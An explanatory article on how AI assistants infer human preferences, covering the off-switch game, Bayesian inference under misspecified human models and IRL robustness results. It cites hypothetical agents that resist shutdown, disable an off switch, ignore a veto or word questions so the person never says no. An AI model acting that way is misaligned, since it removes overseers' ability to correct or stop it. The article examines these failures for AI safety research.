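# Model misspecification versus parameter uncertainty in agents that learn human preferences

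## How an agent learns what a person wants, and why doubt makes it ask

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a machine works out what a person wants from what the person does. The machine treats it as evidence when the person chooses between two options, demonstrates a task, answers a question or presses a stop button. The field exists because people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

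To learn what a person wants from their behaviour, an agent has to assume something about how wants produce behaviour. If Alice skips dessert, she may dislike sweet things or she may have a train to catch. Statisticians call it parameter uncertainty when the agent is unsure what Alice wants but right about how her behaviour reveals it, and model misspecification when the agent is wrong about how her behaviour reveals what she wants. One influential approach to safe AI relies on the agent's doubt, because an agent that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to ask and to accept the answer. The argument for this approach is correct, but it deals only with parameter uncertainty.

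### From choices to beliefs

Take a program, Rob, that books travel for Alice. A reward function assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes Alice likes better. Rob does not know hers, but has two candidates: either a quiet room is worth one unit more to her than a central one, or the other way round. The probabilities Rob gives these candidates before seeing any evidence are the *prior*, here one half each. The *likelihood* is the probability of each thing Alice might do, given a candidate reward function. It amounts to Rob's whole theory of how Alice behaves, so "human model" is a good name for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posterior*, Rob's belief after seeing her choose:

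$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid \text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward})$$

The most common human model is the Boltzmann-rational one. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from a set *C* with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

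β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to choosing the best option every time. At any positive β she still makes mistakes, but she makes large ones less often than small ones.

With β = 1, if Alice prefers quiet by one unit, she picks the quiet room 73% of the time. Seeing her pick it once raises Rob's confidence that she prefers quiet from 50% to 73%, and seeing her pick it three times raises it to 95%. If Rob assumes β = 3 instead, a single choice is enough to reach 95%. Rob's conclusion from the same choice therefore depends heavily on the value of β that Rob assumes.

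Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula as the distribution that assumes the least (the one with maximum entropy) about a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), models of this family have a long history in psychology and economics, and the Boltzmann version has its critics. Its users also disagree about what the randomness represents. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists using the same formula assume the person chooses optimally, for reasons the observer cannot see, while the first Bayesian work in machine learning assumed the person makes errors.

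Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even turning the robot off. A person who turns a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can treat the shutdown as a choice between the two and infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. IRL works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

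It is also inherently limited, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give a simple example: take the logarithm of the probability of each action and call that the reward. This reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it is generally not what the person wants. This matters when circumstances change, because two reward functions that fit everything observed so far can predict different behaviour in a new setting.

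Plain IRL has other faults as a way to build a helpful robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that simply adopts Alice's reward function will try to get coffee for itself in the morning instead of getting it for Alice. IRL also treats Alice as if she were acting alone. If a robot is learning from her, she would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

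Their remedy is a cooperative game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and share a reward function. The human knows the function's parameter, θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over θ. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) list Russell's three principles behind the idea: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

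In this set-up, the robot asks questions without anyone programming it to, because an answer about θ helps it score. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. That method rewards single responses that raters like, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant cut the builder's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158, and the pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the builder alone. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help.

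Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant estimates how much better it would do after hearing an answer than by acting at once, subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying, and asks only if a gain remains. On a household planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions reached 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models without this calculation asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

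### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a single decision to make the case for deferring to a human. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which includes bypassing the human in any way, such as by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can *defer* by proposing the action, waiting, and accepting the human's decision.

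| Robot's move | If the human would approve | If the human would veto |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Defer | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she approves exactly when *U* is at least zero. The paper's first theorem is that deferring is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better than both if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

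The proof takes a few lines. If the robot defers, the human gets *U* when *U* is positive and zero otherwise, which is max(*U*, 0). That is at least as much as *U* and at least as much as zero, whatever *U* turns out to be, so its average is at least as high as the average from acting or from switching off. The advantage over acting is

$$E[\max(U,0)] - E[U] = E[\max(-U,0)],$$

the average harm that a veto prevents, and this is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to *U* < 0. The advantage over switching off is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to *U* > 0.

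The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about *U*, and the proof makes no reference to obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to the theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker. If the human is replaced by a coin flip that approves the action with probability *p*, the robot loses its incentive to defer, because the flip can still veto the action but its result is unrelated to *U*. Deferring is then worth *p* times the average of *U*, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

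*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts a numerical example from Russell. Rob is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, and he believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright therefore has an expected value of 40. If Rob defers to Alice, she approves with probability 0.9, and the values she approves average 45, so deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The extra 0.5 comes from avoiding bookings she would dislike, which have a probability of 0.1 and an average loss of 5.

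Rob is 90% sure and still does better by asking, but only by half a unit. In Russell's original version, the belief runs from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18, so asking gains 8 units, sixteen times as much. If the burden on Alice of reading and answering the question were more than half a unit, Rob would book under the rule of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues.

A designer cannot fix this just by making the agent more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of the customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Uncertainty beyond that made it more likely to wait and less useful.

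### The part Rob never doubts

In the hotel example, Rob is uncertain about *U* but not about what Alice's "yes" means. The figure of 40.5 holds only if Alice approves exactly when the hotel is worth at least zero to her, and Rob knows this about her. Neth calls this perfect access to Alice's preferences, and shows that even slightly unreliable answers can reverse the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the incentive to defer both to uncertainty about the human's preferences and to the assumption that she chooses effectively in line with them. They left misspecified models to future work.

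A robot's model of the human can determine whether it learns what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a case with two possible block structures, where the human's next move is the only clue to which one she wants. If the robot models her as building alone and starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong structure, one move cannot change its belief enough. It will build the wrong structure whatever move she makes, however rational it takes her to be. A robot that starts from the same prior but models her as choosing moves partly to communicate gets the right answer from one block.

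Bayes' rule has two inputs, and error can sit in either. One is P(reward), the spread of belief over candidate reward functions. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which member of an assumed family of models is true, with the family taken for granted, and further observations will often shrink it. The other input is P(choice | reward), the human model. If no member of the family, at any setting, matches the way Alice actually produces her answers, the model is misspecified. (Leaving her true reward function off the list of candidates has the same effect.)

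Whether an assistant has parameter uncertainty or a misspecified model depends on what its designer included in the model. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) studies an assistant that suggests edits for a user to accept or reject. In its model, a user may reject an edit because it is bad or because it is too big a change to check. With the paper's illustrative settings, an edit worth 3 units to the user, at a distance of 3 from the current draft, has a checking penalty of 4.5, and the user rejects it about 82% of the time. An assistant whose model omits this penalty expects a rejection rate of about 5% for an edit that good, so it treats the rejection as strong evidence that the user dislikes the edit. The paper's assistant may be unsure how large the penalty is, but this is parameter uncertainty, and it can learn the size. The simpler assistant can't, because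 its model is misspecified and has no penalty to estimate.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that an assistant may have neither a trustworthy prior nor a robust estimate of the likelihood, so they have a language model score how well each guess about the user's intent fits the conversation.

### What counts as keeping a human in the loop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that an agent's uncertainty about a utility function does not let programmers correct mistakes in the procedure it uses to work out what is right. Their example is an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It will find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

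Since a misspecified agent's own probabilities may give no warning, a test of whether the human still has control should look at what the agent does. A human is in the loop if the agent meets three conditions:

- It asks when an answer could matter, meaning that some possible answer would change which action is best for the person.
- It complies when it disagrees.
- It leaves the means of correction intact. It does not disable the switch, and it does not mislead the person who might press it.

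The last two conditions follow Soares and colleagues, who call an agent corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) contains the formal definition closest to the test. It requires that the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, that the human requests it whenever continuing would be worse in expectation, and that shutting down does no harm on average. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three requirements leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline.

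An agent can meet one condition of the test and fail another. It could ask Alice about the hotel but not defer to her answer, booking it even after she says no. It could obey every instruction but never ask, so that Alice learns of most bookings from her bank statement. Or it could ask and obey, but word its questions so that she never says no.

Rob passes when Alice is reliable. Rob asks because asking is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, and Rob gains nothing by disabling the switch because that amounts to booking outright. But this case doesn't really test the second condition. Alice is never wrong about what she wants, so her veto changes Rob's estimate as well as Rob's instructions, and Rob already agrees with her by the time Rob complies.

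## What Bayesian learning does when the likelihood is wrong

In the hotel example, Alice says yes exactly when she wants the room, but real people also say yes to be nice. Suppose Rob starts sending Alice restaurant suggestions and wants to learn whether she likes them. Rob's human model assumes that she accepts 90% of the suggestions if she likes them and 20% if she dislikes them. Rob starts with even odds that she likes or dislikes them.

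Alice actually dislikes the suggestions, but she accepts 70% of them to be polite. Neither case in Rob's model has a 70% acceptance rate, so the model is misspecified. Bayes' rule still makes Rob very confident in one of the two cases.

### Twenty suggestions to polite Alice

By Rob's model, an acceptance is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable if Alice likes the suggestions as if she doesn't. Each acceptance therefore multiplies the odds of "she likes them" by 4.5. A refusal has probability 0.1 if she likes them and 0.8 if she doesn't, so each refusal divides the odds by 8. Say she accepts 14 of the first 20, which is exactly her true rate. The odds are then

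$$\frac{P(\text{likes} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{dislikes} \mid \text{data})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^{14} \left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{6} = \frac{4.5^{14}}{8^{6}} \approx 5{,}300.$$

Rob is now 99.98% sure of something false.

It is easier to see where this is heading with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into sums. An acceptance adds ln 4.5 = 1.504 to the log of the odds and a refusal subtracts ln 8 = 2.079. Since Alice accepts 70% of the time, the average change per suggestion is

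$$0.7 \times 1.504 - 0.3 \times 2.079 \approx 0.43.$$

Evidence here is measured in *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, and 0.43 nats multiplies them by about 1.5. After another 20 suggestions at the same rate, the odds reach 28 million to 1.

A good prior doesn't protect Rob for long. If Rob had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that Alice dislikes the suggestions, which she does, about 16 suggestions would have brought the odds to even. After 20, Rob would favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1.

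A wrong model can still lead to the right conclusion. The evidence from acceptances and refusals balances out when Alice accepts about 58% of the time. If she were a bit less polite and accepted 50% of the time, Rob's model would still be misspecified, but Rob would become certain of the right answer. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the effect of misspecification on the quantity one cares about can range from "non-existent to profound".

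### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the pseudo-true parameter

The figure of 0.43 is the difference between two distances. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how badly a probability distribution *q* does as a stand-in for the true distribution *p*. Call the surprise of an event minus the logarithm of the probability one gave it, so that improbable events are more surprising. The KL divergence is the extra surprise one suffers, on average, from expecting *q* when the world follows *p*:

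$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping *p* and *q* generally changes the result. For Alice, *p* is 70% acceptance, and Rob's two candidates score

$$D(p \,\|\, \text{likes}) = 0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.154,$$

$$D(p \,\|\, \text{dislikes}) = 0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.583.$$

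Both are wrong, but "likes" is closer by 0.43 nats per suggestion, so it wins.

This is a general pattern. The statistician Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a posterior in large samples when no value of the parameter is correct. Under certain conditions, it ends up confined to the values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If there is just one such value, statisticians call it the *pseudo-true parameter*. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, write it as

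$$\theta^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\theta} D(p \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution that the model predicts at parameter value θ. Gelman and Shalizi also give the speed. After *n* observations, the posterior weight on a value θ is roughly its prior weight times $e^{-n(D(\theta) - D_{\min})}$, where $D(\theta)$ is its divergence from the truth and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest divergence in the family. Rob's belief in "dislikes" therefore shrinks like $e^{-0.43n}$. It would shrink exponentially if the model were correct too, so the speed at which Rob becomes confident is no evidence that the model is right.

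Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the posterior also concentrates near the closest available distributions when a finite number of parameters can't describe the model family. The regularity conditions can be quite mild. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proved results about the posterior's limiting shape, for correct and misspecified models, in which certain curves must be concave but need not be smooth.

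A posterior does not always settle on one point. Berk notes in the abstract that several values can tie for closest, and that the posterior then need not converge. Alice would produce such a tie if she accepted about 58% of suggestions. Rob's log odds would then wander at random with no average drift, in steps of 1.5 up and 2.1 down. After 100 suggestions, Rob would more often than not be over 10,000 to 1 confident in one of the two answers, and which one would be a matter of chance. Over a long enough run, Rob would keep switching between them. Bochkina's review, *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), also describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a blend of several members of the family, which came closer to the truth than any single member could.

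Learning gets more complicated when the agent's actions affect the data it sees. Rob chooses which restaurants to suggest, so Rob's beliefs influence the next observation. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that their actions do not always converge.

### What the width of a posterior measures

People usually measure a Bayesian's uncertainty by the spread of the posterior. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Much of the reason for trusting these intervals is that, when the model is correct and the sample is large, about 95% of them would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times.

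Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that when the model is wrong, the width of the posterior generally does not match the actual scatter of the estimate. The posterior still becomes bell-shaped, and it is centred correctly if the target is the pseudo-true parameter. But its width comes from the model's assumptions about the data, while the scatter depends on the data themselves.

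Their example can be restated with a kitchen scale. A cook weighs a bag of flour repeatedly, believing that the scale's errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram when it is really 3. After 100 weighings, the cook's 95% credible interval is the average plus or minus 0.2 grams, but the correct interval is plus or minus 0.6. The cook's interval contains the true weight only 49% of the time. Further weighings shrink both intervals in proportion, so this coverage stays at 49%. It approaches zero as the scale's true error grows. If the errors are smaller than the cook believes, the interval is too wide.

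At least the cook's estimate is heading for the right weight. In Rob's case the pseudo-true parameter is "she likes them", so an interval with perfect coverage of the pseudo-true parameter would be perfect coverage of the wrong answer. Predictions suffer too, as Wu and Martin (2021) point out in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*: a misspecified model's stated probabilities need not match the frequencies of what happens next, even with unlimited data. Rob will go on expecting Alice to accept 90% of suggestions, and she will go on accepting 70%. (Statisticians have developed repairs that weaken the likelihood or check the model's predictions against the data, but these are additions to Bayes' rule.)

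Rob's remaining doubt, 1 in 5,300, is the probability that Alice dislikes the suggestions *and accepts 20% of them*. Rob has no estimate of the probability that the human model is wrong. The spread of a posterior measures doubt about which member of the family is correct, not about whether any of them is.

Gelman and Shalizi point out that the formal Bayesian agent is certain that some value of its parameter is the exact and complete truth. They don't claim that actual statisticians believe this. Such an agent is also certain in advance that it will learn the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under some technical conditions, a Bayesian's posterior converges on the truth with probability one, as measured by the Bayesian's own prior. An agent whose prior excludes the truth still treats the theorem as applying to it. Before sending Alice any suggestions, Rob therefore assigns probability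 zero to ending up permanently wrong about her.

### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

*Realizability* is the assumption that the agent's family of hypotheses contains the truth. In 1994, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced a standard classification of problems by how far they are from meeting this assumption, in which M stands for the list of models under consideration.

In an *M-closed* problem, the true model is one of the candidates, and the only uncertainty is which one. Problems that literally fit this definition are rare. As an example, Vehtari and Ojanen, in *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection*, suggest a computer simulation in which one of the candidate models generated the data. An experiment where the same programmer writes both the simulated human and the agent's model of her would also qualify, which is a reason to be careful about what its success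 proves.

In an *M-complete* problem, a true model exists and one can reason about it, but it isn't among the candidate models, perhaps because it is too complicated to write out. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, think most researchers see their own subject this way.

In an *M-open* problem, none of the candidate models is believable and nobody can write down a true one. Clarke and colleagues give the example of Shakespeare's collected works, viewed as a string of letters. Shakespeare generated the data, but it makes no sense to model how he did it. They put "the purchases of a consumer over time" in the same class, which is a problem for anyone trying to infer preferences from purchases.

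Authors disagree about where M-complete ends and M-open begins. Clarke and colleagues call a problem M-open if it has no true model that anyone can imagine. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) also counts a problem as M-open if specifying the true model is too hard, or if one lacks the time or expertise to do so. By that standard, nearly all preference learning is M-open. Rob's calculation treats the problem as M-closed because it assumes that Alice either likes the suggestions and accepts 90% of them, or dislikes them and accepts 20%. One could add the possibility that Alice is being polite, but only after thinking of it.

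### Noise, bad priors and unidentifiable wants

Three other problems can look like misspecification from the outside, and more data affects each of them differently.

Noise is randomness in the behaviour that the model already allows for. Suppose an erratic Alice accepts 60% of the suggestions she likes and 50% of those she dislikes, and Rob knows both figures. If she dislikes the suggestions, each answer moves Rob only about 0.02 nats towards the truth on average, so he would need some 420 suggestions to reach 5,300 to 1. That is 21 times as many as polite Alice took to convince him of the wrong answer, but this time he gets the right one. Steinhardt's essay *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* similarly distinguishes misspecification from overfitting. A model overfits when it has too little data and fits the noise, so enough data fixes the problem, but it does not fix misspecification.

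Enough data also corrects a bad prior when the model family is correct. Suppose Alice behaves just as Rob's model assumes, dislikes the suggestions and accepts 20% of them, but Rob starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that she likes them. After five suggestions, Rob is at about even odds. After ten, with two acceptances, the odds are over 800 to 1 that she dislikes them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a general version for a countable list of theories. Under its conditions, the posterior almost surely converges on the true theory if that theory has any positive prior probability. Giving the true theory a prior of zero amounts to leaving it off the list.

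Some quantities are *unidentifiable*, meaning that no amount of the available data could settle them. Suppose Alice accepts 70% of suggestions whether she likes them or not, and Rob knows this. If Rob starts out 50% confident that she likes them, he stays at 50% however many answers he sees, because each answer is equally probable either way. The model is correct, and the posterior shows that Rob has learned nothing, but only because the prior was even. If he had started at 95%, the posterior would stay at 95%, and an onlooker might mistake that for knowledge. Gelman and Shalizi find it "somewhat dubious" to claim that putting a prior on such a quantity resolves the problem, and they prefer methods that report a range.

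These problems can occur together. A person's behaviour may be noisy, her preferences may be unidentifiable from it, and the agent's model of her may be wrong.

### Predicting the behaviour and missing the want

Bayesian learning has a guarantee about prediction that holds even when the model is misspecified, but predicting Alice well doesn't guarantee understanding her. Demski and Garrabrant explain the prediction guarantee in *Embedded Agency* (2019) by treating each hypothesis as an expert whom the learner trusts to some degree. The learner's total surprise never exceeds an expert's by more than the logarithm of one over the learner's initial trust in that expert. If Rob starts with even odds on two hypotheses, Rob's total surprise exceeds that of the better one by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over any number of suggestions.

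The guarantee covers only what Rob can observe. Demski and Garrabrant's list of what can still go wrong without realizability includes bad estimates of *latent variables*, which are quantities in the model that nobody observes directly. A want is a latent variable. Rob sees acceptances and refusals, and Bayes' rule shifts probability toward whichever candidate predicts them better. The label "likes" on that candidate doesn't affect the calculation. Steinhardt makes the same point about economic models that infer a consumer's utility function from purchases, saying that calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one.

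His example is a model of which drinks people buy, with no data on the weather. Customers want cold drinks on warm days, but the model may attribute this effect to another variable that correlates with temperature, or to weak preferences. It can still predict sales well, but the inferred preferences become unreliable when someone uses them in new conditions where the correlation no longer holds.

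Sometimes a wrong model of what a person wants predicts their behavior almost as well as the right one. In a companion essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the person pursues the goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. A learner that compares the models only on accuracy would then pick the wrong one.

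They consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone working towards a goal does a dull task differently from someone who enjoys it, so a system that modelled the goal should predict the details better. They find this reasonable but would not rely on it, because simpler models that ignore the underlying mechanism have made better predictions before. For example, models that treated language as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on the tree-like grammar that linguists describe.

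*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of the gap from an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and vice versa. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that Feed had learned people's automatic reactions, which are a real part of their behaviour but a poor guide to what they want. The difference between the two tools doesn't depend on the survey, whose answers are also behaviour and may have been given out of politeness.

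More of the same click data would have made Feed better at predicting clicks, but inferring users' wants from clicks requires a theory of how wants turn into clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar, where an echo's delay gives a distance only if the speed of sound in water is known. Steinhardt suggests judging an inferred want by whether it predicts behaviour in many different situations, including ones that haven't happened. For Alice, that might mean asking which restaurants she books when the suggestions don't come from Rob. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a system to do this, since the situations that would expose a wrong inference are usually missing from the data.

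## How errors in the model of the human distort the inferred preferences

Politeness is only one way for a human model to go wrong. Steinhardt and Evans list several others in their essay on IRL.

People have biases, and a learner that ignores them can misjudge what people want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine that Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about the result but puts the work off until the last day. A learner watches her work or relax each day and estimates how much she values finishing. If it assumes that she is rational apart from random mistakes, it expects her to do a worthwhile task on day one, so after six days without work it is very confident that she doesn't care. A learner that also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to weigh today's costs far more heavily than tomorrow's, never becomes confident of this. When Alice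 finally does the work, the first learner's estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the whole sequence now looks like random mistakes.

People also act on incomplete information. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes she knew that, it infers that she wanted a walk rather than a drink.

Finally, people have long-term plans, and the data may show only part of them. If a student reads course notes and Wikipedia most days, her browsing log records the reading, but probably not the exam she passes or the internship she gets because of it.

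### A definition of robustness

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how wrong the most common human models can be before the errors matter.

Their framework starts with a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *behavioural model* is a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The Boltzmann formula with a fixed β is one example. The way the person really behaves is another function, *g*. If her true reward function is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$. Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward function $R_h$ that explains this policy according to its own model:

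$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

If *f* and *g* differ, the model is misspecified. For example, suppose polite Alice accepts 70% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 looks for rewards that would produce that rate, and infers that accepting is worth ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 units more to her than refusing.

$R_h$ can differ from $R^*$ and still be close enough, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate therefore sort reward functions into equivalence classes in two ways. The weaker definition counts reward functions as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters to an agent that can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

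They prove that two reward functions give the same ordering exactly when some combination of three operations turns one into the other:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount rate (a reward *n* steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now). Along any path the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting point.
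- *Redistribution* raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another, leaving the action's average unchanged.

A model *f* is then robust to misspecification with *g* if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so the learner ends up in the right class.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, they are also equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
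3. Every policy that *g* can produce is one that *f* can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
4. *f* and *g* are different.

A model that meets condition 2 therefore tolerates exactly those people who behave as it predicts for *some* reward function equivalent to their own.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate apply the definition to three models. The optimality model assumes that the person always acts optimally. In the Boltzmann model, she makes random errors but judges each action as if she will act perfectly afterwards. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, she maximises her reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping her actions random.

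| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ordering matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as every action has some probability and the best actions are always the most probable | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

A person can deviate from the Boltzmann model in many ways, and a learner that uses it will still find the optimal policies if her most frequent action in each situation is the best one. Polite Alice fails this condition because she usually accepts suggestions she would be better off refusing. The procrastinator also fails it because on most days she relaxes when she should work.

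It may seem odd that a wrong β does so little harm, given how strongly it affected what Rob concluded from a single hotel choice. The difference is that these results assume unlimited data. In that case, β only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. A learner that assumed β = 3 would put Alice's preference for accepting at 0.28 units where β = 1 gives 0.85, and the order would be the same. (The scale would still matter if Rob compared this number with something he had measured separately, such as the burden of answering a question.)

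### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate explain the problem with a small example, to which numbers are added here. A traveller can go straight to her destination or make a detour through another town. Two travellers both discount at 0.9 per step and have the same rewards, except that one gets 90 units more for the first leg of the detour and 100 units less for the second. At the start, a loss of 100 one step later counts as a loss of 90, so the changes cancel and both travellers behave identically.

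A robot that assumes a discount rate of 0.95 infers the same reward function for both travellers. But at that rate the changes come to 90 − 95 = −5, so the travellers' two reward functions differ by 5 units on the detour. A robot that plans with this rate will therefore be wrong about at least one traveller. A smaller error in the discount rate doesn't remove the problem, because larger rewards can make the difference just as large.

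A wrong model of the dynamics causes a similar failure. For example, two people walk on an icy grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. The first gets a reward of 1 for any of these. The second gets 2 for each diagonal slip and loses 1 for going straight, which also averages 1. The rewards for steps to the left are the negatives of these, so both walkers prefer right to left. On dry ground, where nobody slips, they would prefer opposite directions. A robot that mistakes the ice for dry ground can't tell them apart from their behavior.

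Errors of this kind are common. Studies of how people discount the future give a wide range of estimates, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than discounting at any fixed rate. The reward functions in the examples are less common, since few travellers gain 90 units on one leg of a journey and lose 100 on the next.

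### From equivalence to distance

The 2023 analysis is limited in an important way because it counts a reward function as wrong whether it gets one trivial comparison backwards or all of them. Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount rate would probably give nearly correct results. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this by replacing equivalence with a distance ranging from 0 to 1.

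To calculate this distance, called STARC, one replaces each reward function with the smallest one that potential shaping and redistribution can turn it into, scales both results to length 1, and halves the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward function, measured as a share of the difference between the highest and lowest expected total reward that any policy can achieve.

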